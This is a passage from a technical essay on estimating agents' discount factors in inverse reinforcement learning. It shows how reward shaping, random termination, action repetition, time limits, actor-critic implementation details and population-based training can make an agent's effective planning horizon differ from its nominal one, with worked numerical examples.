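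Both algorithms rank the agents correctly by patience, but many of the estimated discount factors are wrong. In the toy environment, linear programming gives the second agent a gamma of 0.35, but with the true reward, an agent with that gamma would behave like the first agent. The method chooses the reward with the widest margins, which needn't be the true reward, so there is no reason to expect accurate values.

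The learned rewards did better. In new environments, the average loss in the toy environment was under 1 percent for linear programming and 21 percent for the maximum-entropy algorithm. The average loss was about 4 percent for both algorithms in the big-small environment and zero in the cliff environment. But these tests drew a new discount factor each time and never used the learned ones, so the losses don't measure whether the learned discount factors were right.

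The maximum-entropy algorithm missed the true values even though the grid search found no others. Yao and colleagues explain that the algorithm accepts approximate matches, which allows more solutions than the exact test. It scores solutions by total discounted randomness, which grows with gamma because later steps count for more. Among solutions that fit about equally well, it therefore tends to choose those with a higher gamma. Every discount factor it learned is at or above the true one. Some of the errors are large when converted to horizons. For example, it learned 0.98 instead of 0.9, which is a horizon of 50 steps instead of 10.

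### How a likelihood can favour the wrong gamma

When the discount factor is known, researchers usually solve the maximum-entropy problem by maximizing a likelihood, because the two have the same solution and the likelihood is easier to work with. Yao and colleagues prove that this equivalence breaks down when the discount factors are unknown. The likelihood in question is

L = expected value of [log pi(a0|s0) + gamma log pi(a1|s1) + gamma^2 log pi(a2|s2) + ...]

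Here gamma affects the model's policy and also sets how much each observed action counts. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so a lower gamma can improve the score just by giving less weight to later actions. (The signs in the paper's proof conflict, but differentiating L directly gives this direction.)

In the two-room example, the correct policy scores -0.50 per action on average. The total, L, is -0.50/(1 - gamma), which is -5.0 at gamma = 0.9 and -1.0 at gamma = 0.5. Both discount factors reproduce the policy exactly with a suitable reward, but maximizing L favours 0.5, even if the true value is 0.9. The maximum-entropy score is L with the opposite sign, so maximizing it favours 0.9, even if the true value is 0.5.

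Ordinary maximum likelihood, which gives every observed action the same weight, doesn't have this bias. If the model is right, no policy predicts the agent's actions better on average than the true one, so with enough data the true reward and gamma are among the best solutions. Other pairs may fit equally well, as in the two-room example. Discounting the log-likelihood is standard when gamma is fixed, so anyone estimating gamma this way should check that their software doesn't do it.

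### Why a shorter horizon can predict better

So far the aim has been to recover the agent's own discount factor. Much of inverse reinforcement learning instead aims to predict what a demonstrator would do in states where it hasn't been observed. Xu and colleagues found that using a discount factor below the demonstrator's true one often improves these predictions.

Their explanation is overfitting. With few demonstrations, many combinations of reward and horizon match the observed actions. With a long horizon, the estimated reward in one state affects predicted actions in distant states, so one error can make many predictions wrong. A shorter horizon limits how far such errors spread but misses some of the demonstrator's long-range planning.

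Xu and colleagues express the trade-off as a bound on the value lost by using a learned reward with discount factor g, when the true one is gamma. With n demonstrated actions and a largest possible reward of R_max, the loss is with high probability at most

[2 R_max/(1 - g)^2] × C(g)/sqrt(n) + R_max (gamma - g)/[(1 - gamma)(1 - g)]

where C(g) grows with the number of policies that could be optimal at g. Raising g towards gamma increases the first term and reduces the second, so the best g may lie somewhere in between. As n grows, the first term shrinks and a longer horizon becomes affordable.

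The bound is too loose to use for calculating the best g. If gamma is 0.99 and g is 0.9, the second term alone is 90 R_max, while no policy can lose more than 100 R_max. The proof that C(g) grows with g is valid only if the action with the highest immediate reward in each state is fixed in advance, so that only one policy is possible at g = 0. Without that restriction, any policy is optimal for some reward function even at g = 0, so C(g) doesn't grow at all.

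The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof. Xu and colleagues used four tasks with 100 or 225 states, nine actions and a 10 percent chance of a random move. In two of them the demonstrator collects rewards at a few goal cells, and in the other two the reward depends on coloured objects. The demonstrator's gamma was always 0.99. They chose g by cross-validation:

1. Set aside 20 percent of the demonstrated actions.
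2. Draw 20 discount factors at random between 0 and 0.99.
3. For each one, learn a reward from the remaining 80 percent and work out the optimal policy for it.
4. Keep the discount factor whose policy gets the fewest of the set-aside actions wrong.

They repeated this for ten random environments per task, with different amounts of data. All the candidate discount factors were below 0.99, so the chosen one had to be too. More meaningfully, the chosen values led to fewer wrong actions across all states than 0.99 did. They were also nearly as good as the values chosen by an oracle with access to the demonstrator's whole policy. A second algorithm, which uses a fixed number of steps instead of discounting, gave similar results. Horizons shorter than the demonstrator's 20 steps worked better.

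This is useful for imitating a demonstrator, but the gamma that gives the best predictions can be a poor estimate of the agent's own. In these experiments, the best value started high with very few demonstrations, fell as more were added, and then rose again, although the demonstrator's gamma was always 0.99. With plentiful data, the linear-programming method made few errors at low discount factors and more at high ones, because it could match the demonstrated actions almost one by one without planning.

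Another problem is that the candidates may include too few long horizons. Of 20 discount factors drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.99, on average fewer than one has an effective horizon above 20 steps. To tell whether an agent plans 50 or 500 steps ahead, an observer would need candidates spaced evenly in the logarithm of the horizon, and a test in which those horizons lead to different actions.

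## How reward shaping imitates a longer or shorter horizon

Developers often use reward shaping, which means giving an agent extra rewards during training to help it learn, such as a small bonus for each step towards a goal. This can make an agent with a low discount factor act as if it were planning far ahead, so an observer who doesn't know about the extra rewards will overestimate its horizon. Other forms of shaping can make the horizon look shorter than it is. One form doesn't change the best policy, as long as the bonus and the agent use the same discount factor.

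### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

The harmless form is potential-based shaping, from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer chooses a function Phi, the potential, that gives every state a number, usually a higher one for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s', it receives an extra

gamma Phi(s') - Phi(s)

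Over a whole trajectory these extras nearly all cancel. The first step adds gamma Phi(s1) - Phi(s0). The second step's bonus is discounted once, so it adds gamma^2 Phi(s2) - gamma Phi(s1), which removes the gamma Phi(s1) from the step before. After T steps, all that remains is

gamma^T Phi(s_T) - Phi(s0)

The agent can't change Phi(s0), which depends only on the starting state. If the task never ends and the potential is bounded, the other term shrinks to zero. Shaping then changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. It also lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by Phi(s), so a soft-optimal agent keeps the same action probabilities.

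In an episode that ends, gamma^T Phi(s_T) doesn't vanish, and the agent can often influence where and when the episode ends. The standard remedy is to set the potential to zero in every terminal state, as Bahrpeyma (2026) describes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. If the potential is learned, the designer has to impose this condition explicitly.

Suppose an agent with a gamma of 0.9 can take a reward of 1 now or walk ten steps to a reward of 2. Walking is worth 0.70, so it takes the 1. The designer then adds a potential that starts at 0 and rises by 0.2 with each step, reaching 2 at the end of the walk. If the potential drops to zero when the episode ends, walking is still worth 0.70. If the designer forgets this and leaves the final potential at 2, walking gains 2 × 0.9^11, or 0.63, where the exponent is 11 because collecting the reward takes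 one more action. This raises the value of walking to 1.32, so the agent walks.

Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of additive bonus may make a worse policy look best. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that this remains true even if the designer knows that certain moves are impossible, as long as the agent might still be able to control which of the remaining moves happens.

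These guarantees cover optimal policies, and a trained agent's policy may not be optimal. Bahrpeyma describes a 2003 result by Wiewiora that, for simple tabular learners, potential-based shaping has the same effect on greedy choices as initialising the agent's value estimates to Phi(s). If training stops early, the agent could therefore still be following the potential. In deep reinforcement learning, even adding a constant to the potential can measurably change how well shaping works, although it makes no difference in the idealised theory.

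### When the bonus and the agent use different discount factors

Suppose the designer uses gamma in the bonus, but the agent discounts by gamma'. Adding and subtracting gamma' Phi(s') gives

gamma Phi(s') - Phi(s) = [gamma' Phi(s') - Phi(s)] + (gamma - gamma') Phi(s')

The part in brackets is potential-based shaping for the agent's own discount factor, so it doesn't affect the best policy, but the leftover term, (gamma - gamma') Phi(s'), does. If gamma is larger than gamma' and the potential is positive and highest near the goal, the agent gets a little extra reward for being near the goal and looks more patient than it is. If gamma is smaller than gamma', being near the goal reduces its reward, and it looks less patient than it is.

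Designers can easily create such a mismatch by accident. A designer who rewards the change in potential, Phi(s') - Phi(s), is using a gamma of 1 in the bonus. OpenAI raised its Dota 2 agent's gamma partway through training, and a designer who does the same might forget to update the bonus.

If the bonus in the walking example uses a gamma of 0.99, with the same potential set to zero at the end, each step gives a reward between 0.18 and 0.20, and the drop in potential at the end cancels the final reward of 2. An agent with a gamma of 0.9 values walking at 1.24, so it walks. Shaping has the opposite effect when the bonus uses a gamma of 0.9 and the agent's is 0.95. Without shaping, this agent would value walking at 1.20 and would walk, but shaping lowers that value to 0.79, so it takes the 1. An observer who knows only the original rewards would wrongly conclude that the first agent's gamma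 is above 0.933 and the second's is below it.

### Trading discount for reward

With the right potential, the leftover term can replace any amount of patience exactly. Take an agent with discount factor gamma, reward r and optimal value function V*. Give a second agent a smaller discount factor gamma' and the reward

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + (gamma - gamma') E[V*(s')]

The two agents have the same optimal policy. To prove this, guess that V* is also the second agent's value function. Its Q-values are then

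r'(s,a) + gamma' E[V*(s')] = r(s,a) + gamma E[V*(s')]

The right-hand side is the first agent's Q-value. The largest of these Q-values in state s is V*(s), so the guess is consistent. It must also be correct, because an agent with a discount factor below 1 has only one optimal value function. The two agents therefore have the same Q-values and rank the actions the same way in every state. The same argument works for soft-optimal agents if we replace V* with the smoothed value function.

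Suppose the first agent, with a gamma of 0.99, is at the fork. Its first step leads to a state worth 2 × 0.99^9, or 1.83, so it values walking at 0.99 × 1.83 = 1.81. A second agent with a gamma of 0.5 needs an extra reward of 0.49 × 1.83 = 0.90 for that step to value walking equally. With a gamma of 0, the extra reward has to be the full 1.81. That agent walks because 1.81 is more than 1. It ignores the future, but in this environment it behaves the same as an agent with an effective horizon of 100 steps.

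This reward belongs to the family of rewards that lets one policy fit every discount factor. Potential-based shaping turns it into the state-only substitute from earlier, r + (gamma/gamma' - 1)V. Developers have a practical reason to use this reward, even though rewards in that family can seem contrived.

### Heuristic-guided reinforcement learning

Long horizons make learning slow, because the agent has to work out which early actions led to much later rewards. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, shorten the horizon and give the agent a heuristic h, which is a guess at V*, to make up for what it no longer sees. They choose a number lambda between 0 and 1 and train the agent with

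reward: r(s,a) + (1 - lambda) gamma E[h(s')]

discount factor: lambda gamma

If we write gamma' for lambda gamma, the extra reward is (gamma - gamma') E[h(s')], which is the exchange above with h in place of V*. If h equals V*, or differs from it only by a constant, the best policy for the shortened problem is also best for the original, for any lambda.

Their example is a row of ten states. The agent starts in state 3 and can move left or right, and the two end states are absorbing. There is a reward of 0.1 on the left, while going right involves a penalty of 0.2. With a gamma of 0.9, the best policy is always to go right. Cheng and colleagues then set lambda to 0.5, which lowers the discount factor to 0.45, and try three heuristics:

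| Heuristic | Policy learned with a discount factor of 0.45 |
|---|---|
| Zero in every state | Short-sighted |
| Values of a policy that moves at random | Optimal for a gamma of 0.9 |
| Values of the short-sighted policy | Not optimal for a gamma of 0.9 |

The random policy earns less from the starting state than the short-sighted one, but its values make the better heuristic because they follow the same trend along the chain as V*. So a heuristic doesn't have to be accurate to make an agent look far-sighted. The bad heuristic also leads to the optimal policy once lambda is close enough to 1.

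An observer who tested the second agent against the original rewards would correctly find that a discount factor of 0.9 fits and 0.45 doesn't, but 0.45 fits the rewards the agent was trained on. The difference matters when the environment changes. If someone removed the rewards on the right, an agent that had come to value h for its own sake would still try to reach h.

The full method raises lambda towards 1 during training, so that the agent eventually learns the original task. But lambda doesn't always have to rise much. For a simulated hopping robot, the best schedule kept it close to 0.95 throughout. If the original gamma were 0.99, the agent would train with a discount factor of about 0.94, which gives an effective horizon of 17 steps instead of 100.

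### A progress bonus

A flat bonus for each step is simpler and needs no estimate of V*. Return to the agent with a gamma of 0.9, which values walking at 0.70, and pay it 0.05 for each of the ten steps. The bonuses are worth

0.05 × (1 + 0.9 + ... + 0.9^9) = 0.33

Walking is now worth 1.02, so the agent walks. An observer who ignores the bonus infers that gamma is above 0.933, an effective horizon of at least 15 steps, although the true horizon is 10. An observer who includes the bonus correctly infers only that gamma is above 0.897.

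This bonus isn't potential-based, because the agent gets it only if it walks. To make it potential-based for this agent, the designer would also have to add 0.33 to the reward for taking the 1. The two options would then be worth 1.33 and 1.02, and the agent would take the 1 as before.

Larger bonuses can hide much greater impatience. With a bonus of 0.5 per step, even an agent with a gamma of 0.5 walks, although its effective horizon is only 2 steps. Penalties have the opposite effect. Developers sometimes add a small penalty for every step so that the agent finishes sooner. For an agent with a gamma of 0.95, a penalty of 0.03 per step reduces the value of walking from 1.20 to 0.96. The agent therefore takes the reward of 1 instead, and an observer who ignores the penalty underestimates its discount factor.

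### Small errors in gamma, large errors in reward

Getting the reward wrong can therefore lead to the wrong gamma. Most inverse reinforcement learning has the opposite problem, because it assumes a gamma and then infers the reward. Skalse and Abate (2023) showed in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the assumed gamma is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward is no longer guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one. This result applies to any model of behaviour that potential-based shaping doesn't affect, including models of optimal and soft-optimal agents. The only exception is an environment where the agent's actions never affect what happens next.

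That result left open the possibility that a small error in gamma causes only a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate thought that the optimal policies would presumably be similar. To check this, they needed a way to measure how different two reward functions are. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because doubling every reward makes a large difference to the numbers and none to which policies are better. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a measure called the STARC distance, which works like this:

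1. Collect all the reward functions that differ from the first one only by potential-based shaping, or by moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing its expected reward.
2. Pick the smallest of them, meaning the one whose squared entries have the lowest sum, and divide it by its length.
3. Do the same for the second reward function.
4. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

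The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A small distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimizing one reward function when the other is correct. The ranking of policies depends on the discount factor and the transition probabilities, so the distance does too.

The result for gamma is Theorem 4 in that paper and Theorem 74 in the longer *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). It again covers any model that potential-based shaping doesn't affect. If the observer assumes one discount factor in the model and the agent uses another, the observer can't guarantee that the inferred reward is within any given distance below 0.5 of the true one. This holds however close the two discount factors are, and whichever discount factor is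 used to compute the distance. It requires only that the agent's choice of action affects the transition in at least one state.

By Skalse and Abate's formula, a distance of 0.5 between reward functions corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. That is a large error, but it is not nearly orthogonal, as they describe it, because orthogonal reward functions are about 0.71 apart.

A three-state example from Skalse and Abate shows how this can happen. An agent can go straight to the final state for a reward of 1, or go through a middle state for rewards of 0 and then 1. With a gamma of 0.90, the longer route is worth 0.90. Changing its two rewards to -90 and 101 leaves its value at -90 + 0.90 × 101 = 0.90, so the agent behaves the same way.

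An observer who assumes a gamma of 0.91 sees the same behaviour in both cases and infers a reward that favours the direct route. But at 0.91, the rewards of -90 and 101 make the longer route worth 1.91, so the direct route is the wrong one. In general, two reward functions can produce identical behaviour at the agent's gamma but rank policies in almost opposite orders at the observer's gamma. The observer must give the same answer for both, and that answer must be at least about 0.5 away from one of them.

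This example uses two huge rewards that almost cancel. A smaller version also works, but the change in the second reward has to be more than 9 times the size of the original. If the observer's error were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the change would have to be more than 99 times the original. The theorem is a worst-case result, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge, and a single pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee. An observer can't use it to predict how large the error will be for the rewards agents typically have.

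If the potential never exceeds B in absolute value, a mismatch between gamma and gamma' changes the agent's return by at most |gamma - gamma'| × B/(1 - gamma'), apart from a constant that is the same for every policy. With B = 1, using gamma = 0.90 in the bonus for an agent with gamma' = 0.91 changes the return by at most 0.11, while using gamma = 0.99 for an agent with gamma' = 0.999 can change it by up to 9. A mismatch that looks small can therefore matter for very patient agents, even if the rewards are ordinary.

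Restricting the possible rewards could restore the guarantee. Skalse and Abate say that gamma doesn't affect which policies are optimal if, for example, the agent is rewarded for only one transition. This is true in deterministic environments, but not when chance is involved. Suppose the agent can take a gamble that reaches the reward half the time and otherwise ends the episode, or a safe route that always reaches it but takes ten steps longer. The safe route is better only if gamma^10 is above one half, so gamma must again be above 0.933.

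### What an observer can do

The simplest precaution is to log the reward the agent received in training, including every bonus and penalty, and use that when estimating gamma. The log should also include the discount factor in any shaping term, the potential of the terminal states and, if the designer revised the potential during training, each version of it. Bahrpeyma explains that the bonuses still cancel when the potential changes, but only if each step uses the old state's potential at the time the agent left it and the new state's potential at the time the agent arrived.

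We can't always identify gamma, even from a complete log. Suppose the designer's potential equals V* for a gamma of 0.99. Each step of the walk then gives a reward of 0, while taking the 1 gives 1 - 1.81 = -0.81. Every agent walks under this reward, whatever its gamma, so we can't infer gamma from the walking. We also can't tell from the log whether the agent came to value what it was trained on.

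The observer can also remove the bonus at test time and see whether the agent still walks. This works if the agent plans using a reward function that the observer can edit, or if it keeps learning. It doesn't work for a network that has stopped learning and never sees its rewards, because nothing the network observes has changed. In that case, the observer can change whatever the bonus tracked. For example, if the agent earned bonuses for approaching a flag next to the large reward, the observer can move the flag away from the reward. If the agent follows the flag, it was probably responding to the bonus.

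The most informative approach is to vary the bonus. A developer could train several copies of the agent with the same gamma and different bonuses, and find the bonus at which they start to walk. If the copies learn to act optimally for the rewards they get, each gamma has its own switching point:

| Agent's gamma | Bonus per step at which it starts to walk |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.176 |
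| 0.9 | 0.046 |
| 0.95 | -0.025 |
| 0.99 | -0.085 |
| 0.999 | -0.098 |

The negative numbers are penalties that a patient agent will accept to reach the larger reward. A single choice gives only an upper or lower limit on gamma, but the point at which the agent switches its choice gives an estimate. The estimate is less precise for patient agents, because the switching points for gammas of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by only 0.014 per step.

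## How training can give an agent a different horizon from its nominal discount factor

An agent's effective discount factor can differ from its nominal one even when its rewards are fully logged. Environments end episodes at random, software repeats actions, time limits cut episodes short, and popular algorithms apply gamma in one part of the training update but not in another. These features of training can change the horizon even if the agent learns its task well.

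### Random termination

Suppose an environment has a chance p of ending after each step. This reduces the weight of later rewards in the same way as a rival that might take a monkey's food first. A reward t steps away has an expected weight of

gamma^t × (1 - p)^t = [gamma(1 - p)]^t

If each training step has a probability p of ending the episode, the agent should act as if its discount factor were gamma(1 - p) in an environment that never ends. With a gamma of 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of termination per step, its effective discount factor is about 0.98, and its effective horizon is about 50 steps instead of 100.

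At the fork with a reward of 1 now or 2 after ten steps, an agent with a gamma of 0.95 values walking at 1.20 and walks. If the walk has a 2 percent chance of ending at each step, its value falls to 0.98 and the agent takes the 1. An observer who doesn't know about the terminations will conclude that gamma is below 0.933. Including them in the transition function P avoids this mistake. But if someone later removes the terminations, an agent that has stopped learning will probably still act as if they were there.

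The formula holds only if the chance of termination is the same for every state and action, as *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out. More generally, *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) shows that the weight on a step equals the probability that the episode lasts at least that long. If every length from 1 to 100 steps is equally likely, the weights fall in a straight line, which no single gamma can reproduce. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022), the chance of termination depends on the costs the agent has accumulated, so the discount factor changes with the agent's past behaviour.

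### Repeated actions

Agents that play video games often choose an action once and repeat it for several frames. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) shows that repeating each action d times turns a discount factor of gamma per frame into gamma^d per decision. If gamma is 0.99 per decision and each decision lasts four frames, the discount factor per frame is 0.99^(1/4), or about 0.9975. The horizon is then 100 decisions, or 400 frames.

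An observer who treats each frame as a step could correctly estimate a discount factor of 0.9975 but wrongly conclude that training had made the agent more patient than configured. The opposite mistake is possible if the software applies 0.99 to every frame, because the agent's discount factor per decision is then only 0.961, a horizon of about 25 decisions.

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues report that the original DQN agent for Atari games repeated each action 4 times, and that later agents did better in some games with up to 180 repeats. A gamma of 0.99 per decision gives a horizon of 100 decisions, which is 400 frames with 4 repeats and 18,000 with 180. If episodes also end at random, the termination probability has to be per decision too. With 4 repeats, a 0.1 percent chance per frame is about 0.4 percent per decision, which lowers the effective discount factor from 0.99 to 0.986.

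Action repetition also limits when the agent can change its action. If it skips a small reward for this reason, an observer who assumes it chooses freely at every frame may mistake this for patience.

### Time limits

Many training setups stop each episode after a fixed number of steps. The effect on the horizon depends on whether the agent can see how much time is left and on how the learning algorithm handles the cutoff. Algorithms often learn values by moving V(s) towards r + gamma V(s'). When the task ends, the target is just r because there is no next state. At a time limit, the designer can either use r alone, as if the task had ended, or keep the gamma V(s') term, as if it continued.

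| Agent sees the clock | Values carried past the limit | What the agent learns to plan for |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Rewards up to the limit and none after it |
| No | No | An ending that seems to come at random |
| No | Yes | Rewards beyond the limit, at the nominal gamma |

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) compares all three on a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move gives a reward of -1 and staying still gives 0. Episodes start in a random cell and last at most three steps, and gamma is 0.99 throughout. The agent with a clock goes to the nearest goal if it has time and otherwise stays still. The agent without a clock that treats the limit as a real ending always heads for the nearest goal, even when it can't get there in time. The agent whose value estimates continue past the limit heads for the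 goal with the larger reward.

The second agent's behaviour follows from the termination formula. In cells that aren't next to a goal, the episode continues after a move only two thirds of the time, so the agent learns

V(s) = -1 + (2/3) × 0.99 × (best neighbouring value)

Its discount factor there is 0.66, a horizon of about 3 steps. From a cell two moves from the 20 and six moves from the 50, heading for the 20 is worth 11.5 at this discount factor, and heading for the 50 is worth 3.6. At 0.99, they are worth 17.8 and 41.7. An observer who didn't know about the time limit would think the agent was impatient.

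A clock can make an agent look inconsistent instead. In another of their examples, an agent can stay for a reward of 0, or jump for a reward of 1 and then lose 1 on every later step. If the task never ended, jumping would be worthwhile only for a gamma below 0.5. The agent with a clock waits until the last step to jump, so an observer who ignores the clock would infer a gamma above 0.5 for most of the episode and below 0.5 at the end.

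Pardo and colleagues found something similar in a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. When the robot could observe how much time was left, it learned to throw itself forward just before the episode ended. When training instead included the estimated value of rewards after the time limit, a robot trained on episodes of a few hundred steps kept hopping for at least a million steps. As with the Dota 2 agent's long games, this is only weak evidence of a long horizon.

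### Where actor-critic methods leave out gamma

Many algorithms train an actor, which is the policy, together with a critic, which estimates values. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a widely used example. To maximize the discounted return from the start of an episode, the algorithm should change the actor's parameters in the direction

E[sum over t of gamma^t × psi(s_t,a_t) × Q(s_t,a_t)]

where psi(s,a) is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s. Gamma has two roles here. Inside Q, it discounts the rewards that follow an action. The outer factor, gamma^t, gives less weight to decisions made later in the episode. With gamma at 0.99, a decision at step 500 gets less than 1 percent of the weight of the first one.

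Programmers usually leave out the outer factor. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, reviewed eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library. All eight omitted the factor, and only one of the papers describing them mentioned the omission. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that researchers have often mistaken the shortened formula for the gradient of the discounted return.

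This may not matter if the agent can learn a separate choice for every state, because the outer factor doesn't change which action has the highest Q in a state. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that the usual update can still reach the optimal policy in this setting if the algorithm has exact values. An observer would then recover the critic's gamma. But a neural network uses the same parameters in many states, so improving the choice in one state can worsen the choice in another, and the outer factor affects which state takes priority.

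### An update without an objective

Nota and Thomas prove that the update without the outer factor need not be the gradient of any objective at all. Their example has two states. In the first, one action leads to the second state and the other ends the episode. In the second, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The agent picks the first action of each pair with probability sigma(theta1) in the first state and sigma(theta2) in the second, where sigma is the logistic function. The components of the usual update are

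F1 = gamma × sigma'(theta1) × sigma(theta2)

F2 = sigma(theta1) × sigma'(theta2)

If this were the gradient of some objective, the derivative of F1 with respect to theta2 would equal the derivative of F2 with respect to theta1, because both would be the same mixed second derivative. But the first is gamma × sigma'(theta1) × sigma'(theta2) and the second is sigma'(theta1) × sigma'(theta2), so they differ whenever gamma is below 1. Restoring the outer factor multiplies F2 by gamma, which makes the two derivatives equal.

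In this example the missing objective does no harm, since F1 and F2 are both positive and the agent still learns to collect the reward. The result is worse in a second example from Nota and Thomas, where the agent makes two choices but a single parameter controls both, so it has to use the same probabilities each time. At the first choice, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives -1. At the second, action 1 gives -2 followed by 100, and action 2 gives 2 followed by -100. Gamma is 0.

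Action 1 is better for the first reward and for the total. But the usual update gives both choices full weight and uses only the immediate reward of each. Action 1 gains 2 at the first choice and loses 4 at the second, so the agent learns to take action 2 every time. It gets a first reward of -1 and a total of -99, the worst possible result on both measures. No discount factor makes this policy optimal, even among policies that must act the same way at both choices.

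The proof applies to the basic update, summed over episodes that the current policy generates. Nota and Thomas say that it doesn't show what happens in algorithms that modify this update, such as PPO. They also say that methods without the outer factor work well in practice, and that nobody fully understands why.

### Testing the mismatch

Zhang and colleagues looked for those reasons by running PPO on simulated robots. In their first scenario, the developer wants to maximize total undiscounted reward, so in theory the critic should use a gamma of 1. They tried 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1, and the best value was always below 1. A developer who wants reward over a 1,000-step episode may therefore have good reason to train an agent with an effective horizon of 100 steps.

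Lower discount factors make the critic's training targets less noisy, but this only partly explains their benefit. Zhang and colleagues also trained critics to predict the undiscounted reward over a fixed number of steps, which changes the horizon without reducing the noise in the same way. Intermediate horizons usually worked best when the network learned only the horizons up to the chosen one. But when the network always learned all horizons up to 1,024 steps, the longest was almost always among the best. They concluded that a long horizon makes it harder for the network to learn useful features.

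In the second scenario, the developer does want to maximize the discounted return. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with a version that restores the outer factor, in 12 combinations of robot and gamma. Ordinary PPO did better in 8 of them, even when the researchers scored both versions by discounted return.

They suspected that late steps helped the network learn features that were also useful early on. To test this, they gave the network two policy outputs. One controlled the robot and trained with the outer factor. The other trained with the remaining weight, 1 - gamma^t, and affected the robot only through the layers the two outputs shared. This version beat the single-output version in all 8 cases and roughly matched ordinary PPO in 5 of them.

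Then they reversed the sign of every reward after the point where gamma^t fell below 0.05, which takes 59 steps when gamma is 0.95. Late steps now trained the agent toward the opposite behavior, though they hardly affected the discounted return. Ordinary PPO did much worse than both alternatives in 10 of the 12 cases.

Agents trained with the same nominal gamma can therefore be reliable in different parts of an episode. If the developer included the outer factor, late decisions had little influence on training. Mistakes in them could look like impatience, so early decisions would give a better estimate of the discount factor. Without the outer factor, the algorithm trains late decisions as strongly as early ones, which may make the early ones worse.

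### How lambda shortens credit assignment

PPO usually comes with another setting, lambda, that can shorten the horizon. It belongs to generalized advantage estimation, a method from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, for judging how much better an action was than the policy's average. It starts from the critic's error at each step:

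delta_t = r_t + gamma V(s_(t+1)) - V(s_t)

The estimate for the action at step t is

delta_t + (gamma lambda) delta_(t+1) + (gamma lambda)^2 delta_(t+2) + ...

Terms much more than 1/(1 - gamma lambda) steps away contribute little. With gamma at 0.99 and lambda at 0.95, that is about 17 steps, compared with 100 for gamma alone.

Shrinking the later errors can make the agent less patient, depending on how accurate the critic is. If the critic is accurate, V(s_(t+1)) already accounts for the rewards the agent can expect later, so the later errors average zero and shrinking them loses nothing. If the critic has learned nothing and gives every state a value of 0, each delta is just the reward, and the agent learns as if its discount factor were gamma × lambda.

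At the fork, an agent with a gamma of 0.99 should value walking at 1.81. With a lambda of 0.9 and a critic that always outputs 0, the estimate is 2 × 0.891^10, or 0.63, so training pushes the agent towards the immediate reward of 1. If the critic has instead learned the correct values for every state from the sixth step onward, only five factors of lambda apply, so the estimate is 1.07 and training favours walking. Lambda therefore shortens the horizon only over the part of the walk that the critic hasn't learned.

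Schulman and colleagues make the same distinction more formally. If a developer wants to maximize the undiscounted total reward, a gamma below 1 biases the update even when the critic is accurate, while a lambda below 1 adds bias only when the critic is inaccurate. For a simulated walking robot, they got the best results with gamma between 0.99 and 0.995 and lambda between 0.96 and 0.99. Each step lasted 0.01 seconds, so the nominal horizon was one to two seconds, while episodes lasted up to 20 seconds.

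An observer who knows gamma and lambda can treat gamma × lambda and gamma as rough bounds on the agent's effective discount factor. Other errors in the critic can still move it outside that range.

### Patient behaviour from a gamma of zero

Training can also produce behaviour that looks more patient than the nominal discount factor allows. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous choice:

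| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | -0.5 | -1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it increases the discounted return only if gamma is above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set gamma to 0 and trained the agents with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, which on its own almost never produced cooperation.

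They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. After every interval of T steps, an outer loop ranks the learners by their reward on the interval's last step, replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent, and randomly adjusts the learning rates. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate. An observer would infer a gamma above 0.5 from that behavior, although the agents' nominal gamma was 0.

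One explanation is that the outer loop selects over a longer period than a single step. Learners that have been cooperating tend to have higher rewards when they are ranked, so their parameters spread. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize the total reward over each interval. Cooperation appeared again, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

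Population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals, so something else must also contribute. Krueger and colleagues point to the correlation between an agent's current policy and its previous choice. Suppose five agents all cooperate and one switches to defecting. It gets 0.5, the highest reward, and the outer loop copies it over a second agent. On the next step, the second agent, now also defecting, gets 0.5, while the first gets -0.5 because it defected on the previous step. The outer loop then replaces the first with a copy of the second. This repeats, and defection never spreads to the other three.

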